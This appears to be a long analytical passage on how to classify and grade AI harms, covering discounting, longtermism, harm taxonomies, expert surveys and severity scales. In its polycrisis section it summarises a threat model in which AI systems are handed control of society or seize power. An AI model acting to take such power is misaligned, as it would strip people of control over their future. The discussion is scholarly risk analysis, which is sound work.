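If a government discounts future deaths at 3 per cent a year, it should let a million people die in 500 years if that saves one person now. Parfit calculates that at 5 per cent, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. He concludes that discounting future deaths in this way is indefensible.

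Some of the reasons for discounting are sound but don't apply to deaths. If people are richer in 2100, an extra hundred pounds will matter less to them than to us, but dying will not. Other reasons are that we can't predict the distant future well and that the people we are trying to protect may never exist. Parfit replies that distance in time is only a rough guide to predictability. Physicists can predict how radioactive a barrel of waste will be in a thousand years better than economists can predict next year's share prices. Estimating the chance of each harm directly is more accurate.

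That leaves pure time preference, which means giving a harm less weight only because it comes later. Small differences in the rate greatly change how much distant harms count. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government used 0.1 per cent a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, while his critic William Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent. A million deaths in 200 years count as 819,000 at Stern's rate and 51,000 at Nordhaus's.

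The best argument for pure time preference is that without it, we might have to give up most of what we have for later generations, since there may be thousands of them and each would count as much as ours. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought morality couldn't demand so much, and that people may reasonably favour themselves and those close to them. Another argument is that a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences, and most citizens are impatient.

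A constant discount rate is a poor way of limiting sacrifice, though Arrow may be right that sacrifice should be limited. A mother may favour her own children over strangers, but that gives her no reason to count a stranger in 2500 as a twentieth of a stranger in 2200, as a 1 per cent rate implies. It would be more honest to state only how much present people must give up. Citizens' impatience is a good guide to how they want to spend their own money over their lifetimes, but it does not entitle them to risk other people's lives. A framework should therefore give later deaths and injuries full weight and allow for uncertainty separately.

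### Longtermism and its critics

If we don't discount the future, it can outweigh the present simply because it is long. Greaves and MacAskill note in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) that humanity would last another 200,000 years if it survived only as long as a typical mammal species. Thornley's *Summary* describes strong longtermism as the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. One version is about which actions have the best results, and another is about what we ought to do.

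The basic argument is that the future probably contains vastly more people than the present, and that consequences matter equally whenever they happen. So even a tiny chance of improving the far future can be worth more than a large and certain benefit today. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive.

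In an earlier draft, Greaves and MacAskill responded to the objection that nobody can predictably affect the far future. They looked for attractor states, which are conditions that a civilisation tends to stay in once it has entered them. Extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent world government could be another. They also suggested funding research into other ways that people might predictably affect the far future.

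In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad accepts that the argument may well hold for a philanthropist who can spend money on any cause, but thinks such cases are rare. Harris's *Summary* lists his three reasons. Most actions have effects that fade quickly (rapid diminution). When effects do last, we often can't tell whether they will be good or bad, so the possibilities roughly cancel out (washing out). And even if some available action would do enormous good in the long run, the person deciding may never have thought of it (option unawareness).

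Supporters of longtermism have come to agree with him in part. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, acknowledge that the standard case for longtermism concerns a small set of risks and choices. They ask whether it extends to other projects, such as saving money for later generations to spend or improving moral values and institutions.

MacAskill now thinks that human extinction matters less to the far future than many longtermists assume. He guesses in his Forethought essay that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of space. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth perhaps 75 per cent less to the far future than it first appears.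 He puts more emphasis on lock-in, which could determine what kind of civilisation survives. But his figures are guesses, and a country would be unwise to base its safety laws on another species replacing us.

Thorstad's objections are persuasive about most of what developers do, because nobody can estimate how next month's update to a chatbot will affect people in the year 3000. They are much less persuasive about a decision to give AI systems permanent command of an army, because such a decision is meant to last and to prevent later people from changing it. A framework can treat such decisions as serious without accepting longtermism. It needs only the premise that future people matter, which is a much weaker claim than that they matter more than everyone alive put together.

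### What governments have promised

The United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), which governments adopted at a summit that September, takes up that weaker claim. It defines future generations as all those that "do not yet exist, and who will inherit this planet". It contains ten principles and thirteen pledges. Most of the pledges concern goals governments had already promised to work on, such as peace, equality, education and health. One commits them to use new technologies for good and reduce the risks through "effective, inclusive and equitable governance". The declaration does not mention AI or extinction.

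In the UN Declaration on Future Generations, governments promise to use long-term forecasting, assess the effects of policies in advance, prepare for global shocks, and measure progress by more than economic output. They also "take note" of a proposal to appoint a UN envoy for future generations, which does not commit them to appointing one. The General Assembly will review progress during its 83rd session, which begins in September 2028.

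The declaration sets no targets and creates no court or penalty, so a government that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment at the review. Governments also softened its wording. The United Nations' *Zero Draft of the Declaration on Future Generations* (2024) stated that leaders had repeatedly reaffirmed their "obligations to future generations", while the final version refers to a "pledge".

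Its definition covers both people who will exist regardless of present policies and people whose existence depends on them, because both will inherit the planet. The definition does not clearly apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to inherit it. The commitment to assess policies in advance could still be useful for lock-in, because assessors can ask whether the people who inherit a policy will be able to undo it.

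## How the four categories overlap

Each of the four categories describes a different feature of a harm, so one event can be an existential, epistemic, societal and intergenerational harm at the same time.

| Name | Question about the harm | Other possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | How large and how permanent is it? | A bruise, or a war from which people recover |
| Epistemic | Which good does it damage? | Health, property or freedom |
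| Societal | Who or what bears it? | One person, a company or an animal |
| Intergenerational | When do the bearers live? | Now |

A harm can often have one of these features without the others. If a chatbot's false advice costs a pensioner his savings, the harm is epistemic but not existential, societal or intergenerational. If a power cut stops a country from holding an election on time, the harm is societal, even if nobody believed anything false.

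The four categories are not fully independent. Permanent disempowerment would affect people who live later, whereas extinction would leave no later people to harm. "Societal" describes both what people lose and who loses it, since fair elections, for example, are both valuable and shared. For the same reason, damage to newspapers and universities is usually both epistemic and societal.

If a framework lists the four categories side by side, two assessors can correctly put the same harm in different categories, and one assessor can put it in all four and count it four times.

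### One assistant over twenty years

Suppose most people in a country come to rely on the same AI assistant for questions about medicine, law, money and the news. Its makers require 99 per cent of its answers to be correct, and it meets that standard every year. If 30 million people each ask it ten questions a day, it gives three million wrong answers a day without any system failure. At first, people catch most of the mistakes that matter. But they gradually stop learning how to check, and the institutions that used to check for them lose their customers.

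| Year | What has happened | Categories that apply | How an assessor could count a loss twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant wrongly tells a tenant that her landlord can evict her, and she moves out | Epistemic | Adding her false belief to her lost home, if the belief was bad only because it cost her the home |
| 8 | Legal advice centres and local newspapers have closed, and most adults can't check an answer themselves | Epistemic, societal | Entering the closures once as damage to knowledge and again as damage to society |
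| 15 | Children born since the launch have never learned to check answers, and few people could teach them | Epistemic, societal, intergenerational | Entering the closures again as a loss to the young, if the year 8 entry already covered later years |
| 20 | The last people who could check the assistant have retired | Epistemic, societal, intergenerational | Listing deaths from unnoticed mistakes separately, if the grade for epistemic harm already allows for them |

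Tests of the assistant would give the same result in year 20 as in year 1, because its accuracy has not changed, but people now notice fewer of its mistakes. Monitoring might not help either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and must then rely on reports from the people affected. In this country, those people don't know that anything is wrong.

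The closures in year 8 are a societal harm because they also affect tenants who have never used the assistant. A second entry for the closures is justified only if other people lost something or the same people lost something else. The lost wages of the reporters who lost their jobs justify a second entry because they are separate from the town's loss of its newspaper.

For the year 15 entry, an assessor has to compare how young people are faring with how they would have fared without the assistant. The assistant will also have affected who was born, so part of this entry depends on accepting an impersonal principle like Parfit's.

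Even in year 20 the harm is not existential, because other countries still have doctors, lawyers and reporters who could retrain people. If every country had relied on the assistant, and people everywhere had permanently lost the ability to steer their own future as a result, all four categories would apply. "Existential" would then describe the size and permanence of a loss already on the list, rather than add a new one.

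Under the test Sienicki and Sienicki propose, statistics on newspaper closures would be good evidence that the country was losing its means of checking, but poor evidence that the loss was permanent.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a similar process on a smaller scale. Communities that use proprietary AI to manage local resources lose the skill to manage them without it. Their dependence on the system concentrates power and seems to confirm that they needed AI in the first place.

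### Bostrom's grid

In 2002, Bostrom published a grid of scope and severity, an early attempt to separate some of these features. In 2013, he expanded it to 15 cells and gave an example for every cell except the existential one.

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |
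| Trans-generational | One species of beetle lost | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01°C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

Trans-generational risks affect humanity for many generations, while pan-generational risks affect all or nearly all future generations. The term "crushing" replaces the 2002 term "terminal", which already covered life imprisonment and permanent enslavement as well as death.

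On this grid, any harm counts as existential if it is severe enough and affects enough generations, whether it starts with a virus or a dictatorship. This is a useful correction to lists that treat "existential" and "epistemic" as mutually exclusive.

Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objects to an earlier version of the expanded grid because its scope axis combines how many people a harm affects at one time with how long it continues to affect people. A survivable genetic mutation that one family passes down indefinitely has no place on that axis. The assistant in year 20 is hard to place for the same reason, because it has affected only one country but more than one generation. Torres solves the problem by proposing a separate axis for time.

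The grid also has no axis for what a harm damages. It includes harms to a painting, a beetle and a car without separating them by type. An assessor could therefore place a collapse of shared knowledge on the grid but could not mark it as epistemic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists 11 dimensions of harm from an earlier study, including the type of harm, the type of entity harmed, severity, reversibility and timeframe. These five are enough to answer all four questions.

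### How existing taxonomies handle the overlap

People who classify AI incidents mostly use lists of harm types. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* extends CSET's list for use in the AI Incident Tracker, which classifies publicly reported incidents. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes 66 types of harm in 11 categories. The table shows how each would apply to the assistant.

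| Taxonomy | What an assessor could record | What an assessor would struggle to record |
|---|---|---|
| CSET framework | The tenant's lost home, as tangible harm | Newspaper closures with many causes besides the assistant |
| MIT tracker | The tenant's false belief, under epistemic harm | The gradual loss of skill across the country |
| 66-type taxonomy | Lost trust in shared sources, and damage to institutions | Harm to people who are not yet born |

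CSET's definition of AI harm has four elements: an entity, a harm or a reasonable chance of one, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. A harm can count even if the system did not fail. Requiring a direct link keeps doubtful cases out of the data, but it also excludes much of what happens to the country after year 1, when the assistant is one influence among many.

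Hoffmann and Frase call a harm tangible if outsiders can observe and verify it, like a broken arm, and intangible if they can't, like a loss of trust. People often disagree about intangible harm. In October 2020 a Scottish football club's AI-operated camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the action. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress and were therefore harmed.

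One event can cause both tangible and intangible harm. The Dutch tax authority used a system that led it to wrongly accuse thousands of families, disproportionately immigrants, of benefit fraud. The families' debts were a tangible harm, and the unequal treatment was an intangible one. Recording both isn't double counting, because being in debt is a different wrong from being singled out for one's nationality.

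The MIT tracker has 13 categories. Ten are based on CSET's, and epistemic harm is one of the three additions. An AI model rates each incident in every category, so adding up the category totals would count many incidents more than once. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also says that the scale can't capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as the displacement of workers.

This limitation makes the totals easy to misread. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the tracker, of which only 24 (1.6 per cent) are in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm. This small share doesn't show that such harm is rare, since a job that a company never creates doesn't generate an incident report. The data include separate ratings for direct and indirect harm, which helps to prevent double counting.

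*AI Harmonics* (2025) uses a different collection of incidents, and its annotators record the type of harm separately from the group that suffers it. They can therefore describe an incident as epistemic without deciding whether it is also societal.

Khan and Prithula aim for categories that don't overlap. They tested each category and found that removing it would leave some harms impossible to describe. This shows that every category is necessary, but necessary categories can still overlap. For example, an assessor could enter the same layoff as "Workforce and Employment Harm" and as "Job Loss and Economic Insecurity", which are in different categories.

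Their scheme includes knowledge in two places. "Collapse of Epistemic Trust" is a type of harm, and "Epistemic Foundations", such as journalism and peer review, are on a separate list of entities that can be harmed. That list includes the dead, whose reputations people can damage, but not the unborn. The scheme covers effects on later generations through the duration of a harm. Extinction has no type of its own, so an assessor would presumably have to record it as bodily harm to everyone.

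Khan and Prithula also rank the 11 categories by how irreversible they are, and put physical or medical harm third. But that category includes both bruises and deaths, so it would be better to record permanence for each harm than for each category. Their treatment of diffuse harm is more useful. They list "scalability" as a feature of harms that are minor individually but severe when repeated across a population, which describes the assistant well.

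Sidhu and colleagues ask whether any taxonomy of incidents can cover everything without overlaps and still be detailed enough to be informative. They think several taxonomies can be useful, because people use them to answer different questions. They are more worried about inconsistent definitions of an incident, because definitions determine legal duties. Overlap among the four proposed kinds of harm is harmless as long as an assessor answers the question for each kind separately and counts each loss only once, even if it falls under several kinds.

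### Harms and causes of further harm

Some lists mix harms with their causes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years. One of the five they rated most severe was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or countries race to develop AI and release unsafe systems. A race does harm indirectly, by making other harms more likely, and those harms may already be on the list.

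Assuming no extra precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, and the other six more than 5 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 89 per cent or higher, but they overlap heavily. For example, Saeri and colleagues note that AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the experts had the same few disasters in mind for most of the risks, the combined chance could be much closer to the 21.5 per cent they gave for dangerous capabilities alone.

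In *The Precipice*, Ord offers a better way to handle causes. He uses the term "existential risk factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, as the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* explains. A risk factor need not itself be a harm. Grey and Segerie similarly separate "risk amplifiers", such as races between companies and indifference to safety, from the risks they worsen.

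Losing the ability to check the assistant is a harm in itself and also causes further harm. Suppose this loss raises the yearly chance of a prescribing error that kills 1,000 people from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. That adds an average of 20 deaths a year, which an assessor should record as deaths. The entry for epistemic harm should then cover only what else people have lost, such as their understanding of their own treatment.

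### How harms can combine into a catastrophe

Harms can also make one another worse. *What is a global polycrisis?* (Lawrence, Janzwood and Homer-Dixon, 2022) uses "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that become entangled and do more harm together than they would separately. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three ways crises can become entangled: several systems can be under the same stress, a crisis in one system can set off a crisis in another, or crises can feed back into each other.

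The philosopher Adam Bales applies the idea to AI. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks the model into three claims:

1. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and greater concentration of wealth and power.
2. Interactions between these harms will make the total much worse than the sum of the harms in isolation.
3. The total will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

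He starts with the fairly mild assumptions that no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has unlimited ambitions.

The second claim relies mainly on the idea that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is wrong and to pass laws against monopolies. Wealth and power then become more concentrated. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so they have less reason to fix public problems. Everyone else becomes more alienated, which may make them more receptive to disinformation, and the process repeats. Each new emergency also uses up resources, as Covid did in British hospitals.

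Bales says such loops are most worrying when their effect fades slowly or not at all. If each trip round the loop adds half as much harm as the one before, the total is only twice the initial harm, but if each adds 90 per cent as much, the total is ten times the initial harm. If each trip adds at least as much harm as the one before, the harm grows until something breaks the loop.

Interactions also make it hard to say how much harm each cause does. Suppose disinformation alone would do 10 units of harm and concentrated power alone would do 10, but together they do 50. Preventing either one would avoid 40 units. An assessor who attributes 40 to each therefore counts 80 units of harm when there are only 50. It is more accurate to attribute 10 to each and record the other 30 as harm from the combination.

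Bales describes three routes from a polycrisis to an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain so much power that nobody can remove it. Competing organisations could hand decisions to AI systems until those systems run most of society and pursue measurable targets, such as economic output, instead of what people care about. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier if they already held much of it and people were too divided to respond.

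The first two claims are much easier to believe than the third. Inequality and disinformation already exist, and each plausibly makes the other harder to fix. But Bales calls the routes to catastrophe speculative, and he deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. He acknowledges that harms can also reduce one another, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation. When he finished the paper in February 2025, he also thought disinformation campaigns had probably had little effect on election results so far.

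He suggests that efforts to reduce the risk might focus on preventing extreme concentrations of power and protecting people's ability to think and cooperate. Both are sensible even if a polycrisis is unlikely, because a country with working newspapers, courts and elections has a better chance of noticing a fault in its AI systems and getting it fixed, whichever kind of harm the fault would cause.

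## Grading unlike harms on one scale

Even after counting each loss only once, an assessor has a list of unlike harms, such as two deaths, a rigged election and 5,000 lost jobs. To decide which danger to tackle first, she needs some idea of how bad each harm is. Deaths are the obvious measure, because people can count them and almost everyone agrees that more deaths are worse. But many epistemic and societal harms kill nobody, so somebody has to decide how many deaths each one is equivalent to.

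### A scale made from deaths

Wisakanto and colleagues grade harm on six Harm Severity Levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The numbers come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on). The upper end of level n is

F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

where F(k) is the kth number in the sequence. Worked out, the levels end at:

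- Level 1: 21
- Level 2: 21 × 34 = 714
- Level 3: 714 × 55 = 39,270
- Level 4: 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- Level 5: 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320
- Level 6: 503,284,320 × 233, or about 117 billion

Each level ends, after rounding, where the next one starts. Wisakanto and colleagues used Fibonacci numbers because they wanted steps that grow, as AI's effects can cascade from a local incident to the whole world. The numbers have no special connection with harm, and the starting point was picked because it gave practical levels. A scale that multiplied by ten at each step would need ten levels to reach the world's population. This scale has only six, so some are very wide, such as level 5, which covers both 4 million and 400 million deaths.

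They then matched other harms to each level. The table shows some of them, with the lower end of each range.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Social disruption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | Large protests that disrupt the economy | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | Riots in several cities | A plane crash |
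| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Widespread rioting, or martial law | The September 11 attacks |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | Severe destabilisation of several states | The Iraq War, or Brexit |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | Breakdown of social order in dozens of countries | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn a living | Widespread collapse of civilisation | A third world war |

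Most of the damage column follows from a rate of $10 million per death, which is close to what American agencies use when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Most of the jobs column follows from a rate of about 300 people out of work per death. Two entries don't fit these rates and are probably misprints. Level 4 damage should start at $400 billion, and level 5 job losses at about a billion people. The damage entry for level 6 doesn't fit either. At $10 million each, 500 million deaths would come to $5,000 trillion, and the table may depart from the rate because there isn't that much property in the world to destroy.

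Together, the two rates imply a value of about $33,000 per person for a year or more of unemployment. That is plausible for lost wages, but it leaves little for the worry, the lost skills or the loss of bargaining power. If each of the 700,000 white-collar jobs that the United States has lost since April 2023 had put somebody out of work for a year, the total would count the same as about 2,300 deaths. It is hard to say whether that is too many or too few. The scale's designers explain the matching in one sentence, as a translation of deaths into "isolevels", or levels of equal severity, but they give no reason to accept the result.

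The social column is even harder to defend, because it has no exchange rate. Large protests are at the same level as a death, although a society sometimes corrects a wrong through protest. Many British voters would deny that Brexit was a harm, let alone one comparable to the Iraq War.

The table has no column for damage to knowledge, but Wisakanto and colleagues grade some cases of it elsewhere. They put knowledge collapse and over-dependence on AI "in a group of notable size" at level 2, alongside a plane crash. Unprecedented social control and oppression are at level 5, and AI that robustly disempowers humanity is at level 6, whether or not anybody dies. These placements are reasonable, but they come from judging the harms directly, with deaths used only to label the levels.

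Level 6 covers both 500 million deaths and extinction. A pandemic that killed 500 million people would leave more than seven billion alive, and they could presumably rebuild. Even Parfit's two wars, one killing 99 per cent of people and the other killing everyone, are both at level 6. The formula does not help, because its upper end of 117 billion is about 14 times the number of people alive. A seventh level would solve the problem if it were defined by permanent loss rather than a larger number of deaths.

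### How 272 experts graded AI's risks

Saeri and colleagues used another scale in their Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so some risks had many more raters than others. For example, 163 experts claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency and 34 in environmental harm.

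For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels to show how severe they expected the harm to be over the next five years. The researchers described each level in ten columns, partly adapted from CSET's work on AI harm. Three of the columns are enough to show why it is difficult to grade unlike harms on one scale.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
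| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Up to $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
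| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse, or authoritarian lock-in |

An authoritarian takeover is therefore on the same level as up to a million deaths, and moves to the top level only if the regime becomes locked in. Saeri and colleagues admit that lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Election interference is on the same level as non-fatal injuries and losses of up to $1 million, which is far too low for a stolen national election. A loss of $50 billion has no level. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the threshold for financial catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. They left the gap to avoid adding a sixth level.

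This scale also differs sharply from the one made from deaths. Its top level starts at either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which equates each death with $100,000. Wisakanto and colleagues usually equate each death with $10 million, so a loss of $100 billion would equal only 10,000 deaths. Since the two scales differ by a factor of 100 on the easiest comparison, between deaths and money, there is little reason to trust either on how many deaths a democracy is worth.

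The thresholds affect what the experts' answers mean. The experts gave most of the 24 risks at least a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe within five years, but an expert could have reached that figure by expecting a $100 billion loss and no deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Forecasters also tend to be less pessimistic than specialists, but much of the gap between the estimates probably comes from the different definitions of catastrophe.

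The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity, assuming no extra precautions except in the last column.

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, per cent (95% interval) | The same chance with cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5 (16.9 to 26.4) | 12 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6 (12.0 to 21.6) | 7 |
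| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0 (15.1 to 27.5) | 12 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0 (12.1 to 24.8) | 11 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8 (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5 and 10 |

The order within this group means very little, since only 0.05 of a point separates first place from fifth. The averages can also hide large differences in harm, because they treat every step on the scale as the same size. Suppose one risk is certain to do "substantial" harm, and another has an even chance of doing either negligible or catastrophic harm. Both average 3, but the first would kill fewer than 100 people, while the second could kill more than 500,000 on average. The column for the chance of catastrophe is a better guide to the worst outcomes.

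Environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) are not among the top five, but the experts still put the chance of catastrophe from each above 10 per cent even with precautions. They may have thought that ordinary precautions work less well against slow harms than against weapons.

When Saeri and colleagues asked all participants to name the three risks that concerned them most, no more than 27 per cent chose any one risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, followed by power centralisation and disinformation. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but only 20th for severity. One explanation the researchers offer is that experts worried about something the severity scale doesn't fully capture. This seems likely, because none of the scale's ten columns covers people losing skills or judgement.

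The experts agreed much more about who is exposed than about how severe the harms will be. For questions about exposure and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. Where the median answer was that a group was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent of the ratings met this test, compared with 14 per cent where the median was "moderately vulnerable". The experts mostly thought users and the public were the most exposed, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI the most responsible. The researchers set no consensus test for severity, and report that experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophe was.

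A scale can also make a risk look small if it doesn't measure harm to those the risk affects. The survey asked experts about harm to AI systems themselves, but every column of its scale describes harm to people, institutions, property or the environment. The experts found the question hard to interpret. The researchers left the result out of their main charts and warn that the low ratings don't show that the risk is unimportant.

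### Goods with no common measure

Better research might narrow the gap between the two scales, but some philosophers think that certain goods have no common measure. Suppose an assessor can't decide whether ten years without free elections in her country would be worse than 50,000 deaths. If the two were equally bad, 50,001 deaths would be worse than the ten years, but she can't decide that either. So neither is worse, and they are not equally bad. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz treats this pattern as the mark of incommensurability.

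Others explain the pattern differently. Ruth Chang says such things are "on a par", meaning people can compare them, but not precisely. John Broome thinks the word "worse" is vague, so the deaths don't become worse than the lost elections at any sharp point. On all three views, it is a mistake to look for the exact number of deaths that equals a lost democracy.

This is a strong objection to exact exchange rates, such as 300 jobs per death, but a weaker one to wide levels. Ten years without elections is surely worse than one death and less bad than the death of everyone in the country. An assessor can use a single level if her uncertainty falls within it, and otherwise record a range, as Wisakanto and colleagues allow. A range is less convenient than a single number but reflects her uncertainty more honestly. On their scale, a regime that might be as bad as one million deaths or 100 million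 would be "level 4 to 5".

A different worry is that no number of small harms can outweigh a death. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many millions are watching. Losing a job for a year is much more serious than missing part of a match, so enough lost jobs may well outweigh a death. It is less clear that making 100 million people slightly worse informed could outweigh one, if this never leads to anything more serious.

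Governments do make such trades, though. They set speed limits at which some people will die so that millions of others can arrive a few minutes sooner, and few voters object. Perhaps this is acceptable because each driver runs a small risk and also benefits, whereas Jones is already suffering for other people's entertainment. If so, an assessor also needs to know whether the people harmed by a product are the same people who benefit from it.

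### Harms with no event to grade

An assessor grading a slow harm must first choose the period over which to count it. Suppose AI puts 100,000 people a year out of work for at least a year. On Wisakanto and colleagues' scale, this harm would be level 2 in an assessment covering one year. In an assessment covering five years, the same harm would affect 500,000 people and be level 3.

Dividing the harm among companies has a similar effect. If ten companies each put 50,000 people out of work, each company's assessor records level 2, and nobody records the level 3 harm the companies do together. Wisakanto and colleagues try to prevent this by asking assessors to consider "accumulation", in which small harms build up into a large one, and "correlation", in which many users or copies of a system cause the same harm. These prompts are useful, but the summary of their assessment gives the highest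 risk level found rather than a total, so ten level 2 harms stay at level 2 unless somebody thinks to assess them together.

In the first draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) defined intolerable risks only by what malicious people could do with a model. After workshops with outside experts, they added slow, cumulative effects such as large-scale discrimination and unchecked automation of work, and they now expect these to be the most likely of the insidious risks. They suggest measuring any increase in risk against a suitable baseline.

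Measuring against a baseline suits slow harms better than counting incidents. A water company measures the lead in its pipes before anyone is poisoned. Likewise, a regulator could track how many newly trained doctors can find a growth without AI, and set a level below which hospitals must act. The regulator would still have to choose that level, but wouldn't have to convert it into a number of deaths.

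### When severity is infinite

The opposite problem arises at the top of the scale. If an assessor treats an existential catastrophe as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of one outweighs every lesser harm, including the certain deaths of a billion people. Risk calculations usually multiply severity by probability, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then count the same as a one-in-two chance, and a precaution that reduced the risk from one in two to one in a trillion would appear to achieve nothing. The same problem arises in Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven makes even a tiny chance that God exists decisive.

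A very large finite number leads to a milder version of the problem. If extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, as Bostrom calculated, then a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. An assessor who accepted this could justify almost any precaution, however expensive, by citing an extinction scenario that she couldn't entirely rule out. Discounting later lives would shrink the number, but it would count those lives for less than they are worth.

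Wisakanto and colleagues avoid the problem by having assessors look up the severity and probability in a table, rather than multiply them, to get a risk level from 0 to 9. For outcomes in the top severity level, a chance of one in ten or more gives a 9, and one in 50 million gives a 6. A chance of one in a trillion or less gives a 0, however severe the outcome.

Ignoring such tiny probabilities is sensible for a single product. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion risk from a one-in-a-billion risk for a new kind of system, because the chance that the assessor has reasoned wrongly is far larger than either. But a cut-off is risky for a regulator who oversees many products. If a million products each had an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a catastrophe, each would score 0, even though the combined chance would be about one in a million, which scores at least 6.

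The best solution is to limit the probability of the worst outcomes without deciding exactly how bad they are. Aviation engineers do this when they require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. A regulator could similarly set a maximum chance of existential catastrophe for the whole industry and divide it among developers. She would still have to justify the limit, and nobody can yet measure an AI system's risk nearly as well as engineers can measure a jet engine's. But even a rough limit would let her compare systems, which she couldn't do if she treated the worst outcomes as infinitely bad.

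### Separate scales and plain rankings

Giving each kind of harm its own scale also avoids doubtful equivalences. Raman and colleagues decline to recommend a standard severity scale. They discuss eight categories of risk, including cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. They want developers and governments to agree on limits with outside experts and affected groups, using numbers and written judgements.

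With separate scales, an assessor can often choose between two products without weighing one kind of harm against another. If one version of a chatbot is at level 2 for deaths and level 3 for damage to democracy, and another is at levels 3 and 4, the first is better on both counts. But if the second version is at level 1 for deaths and level 4 for damage to democracy, somebody has to decide which matters more. That decision is at least visible, whereas on a single scale the designer has already made it.

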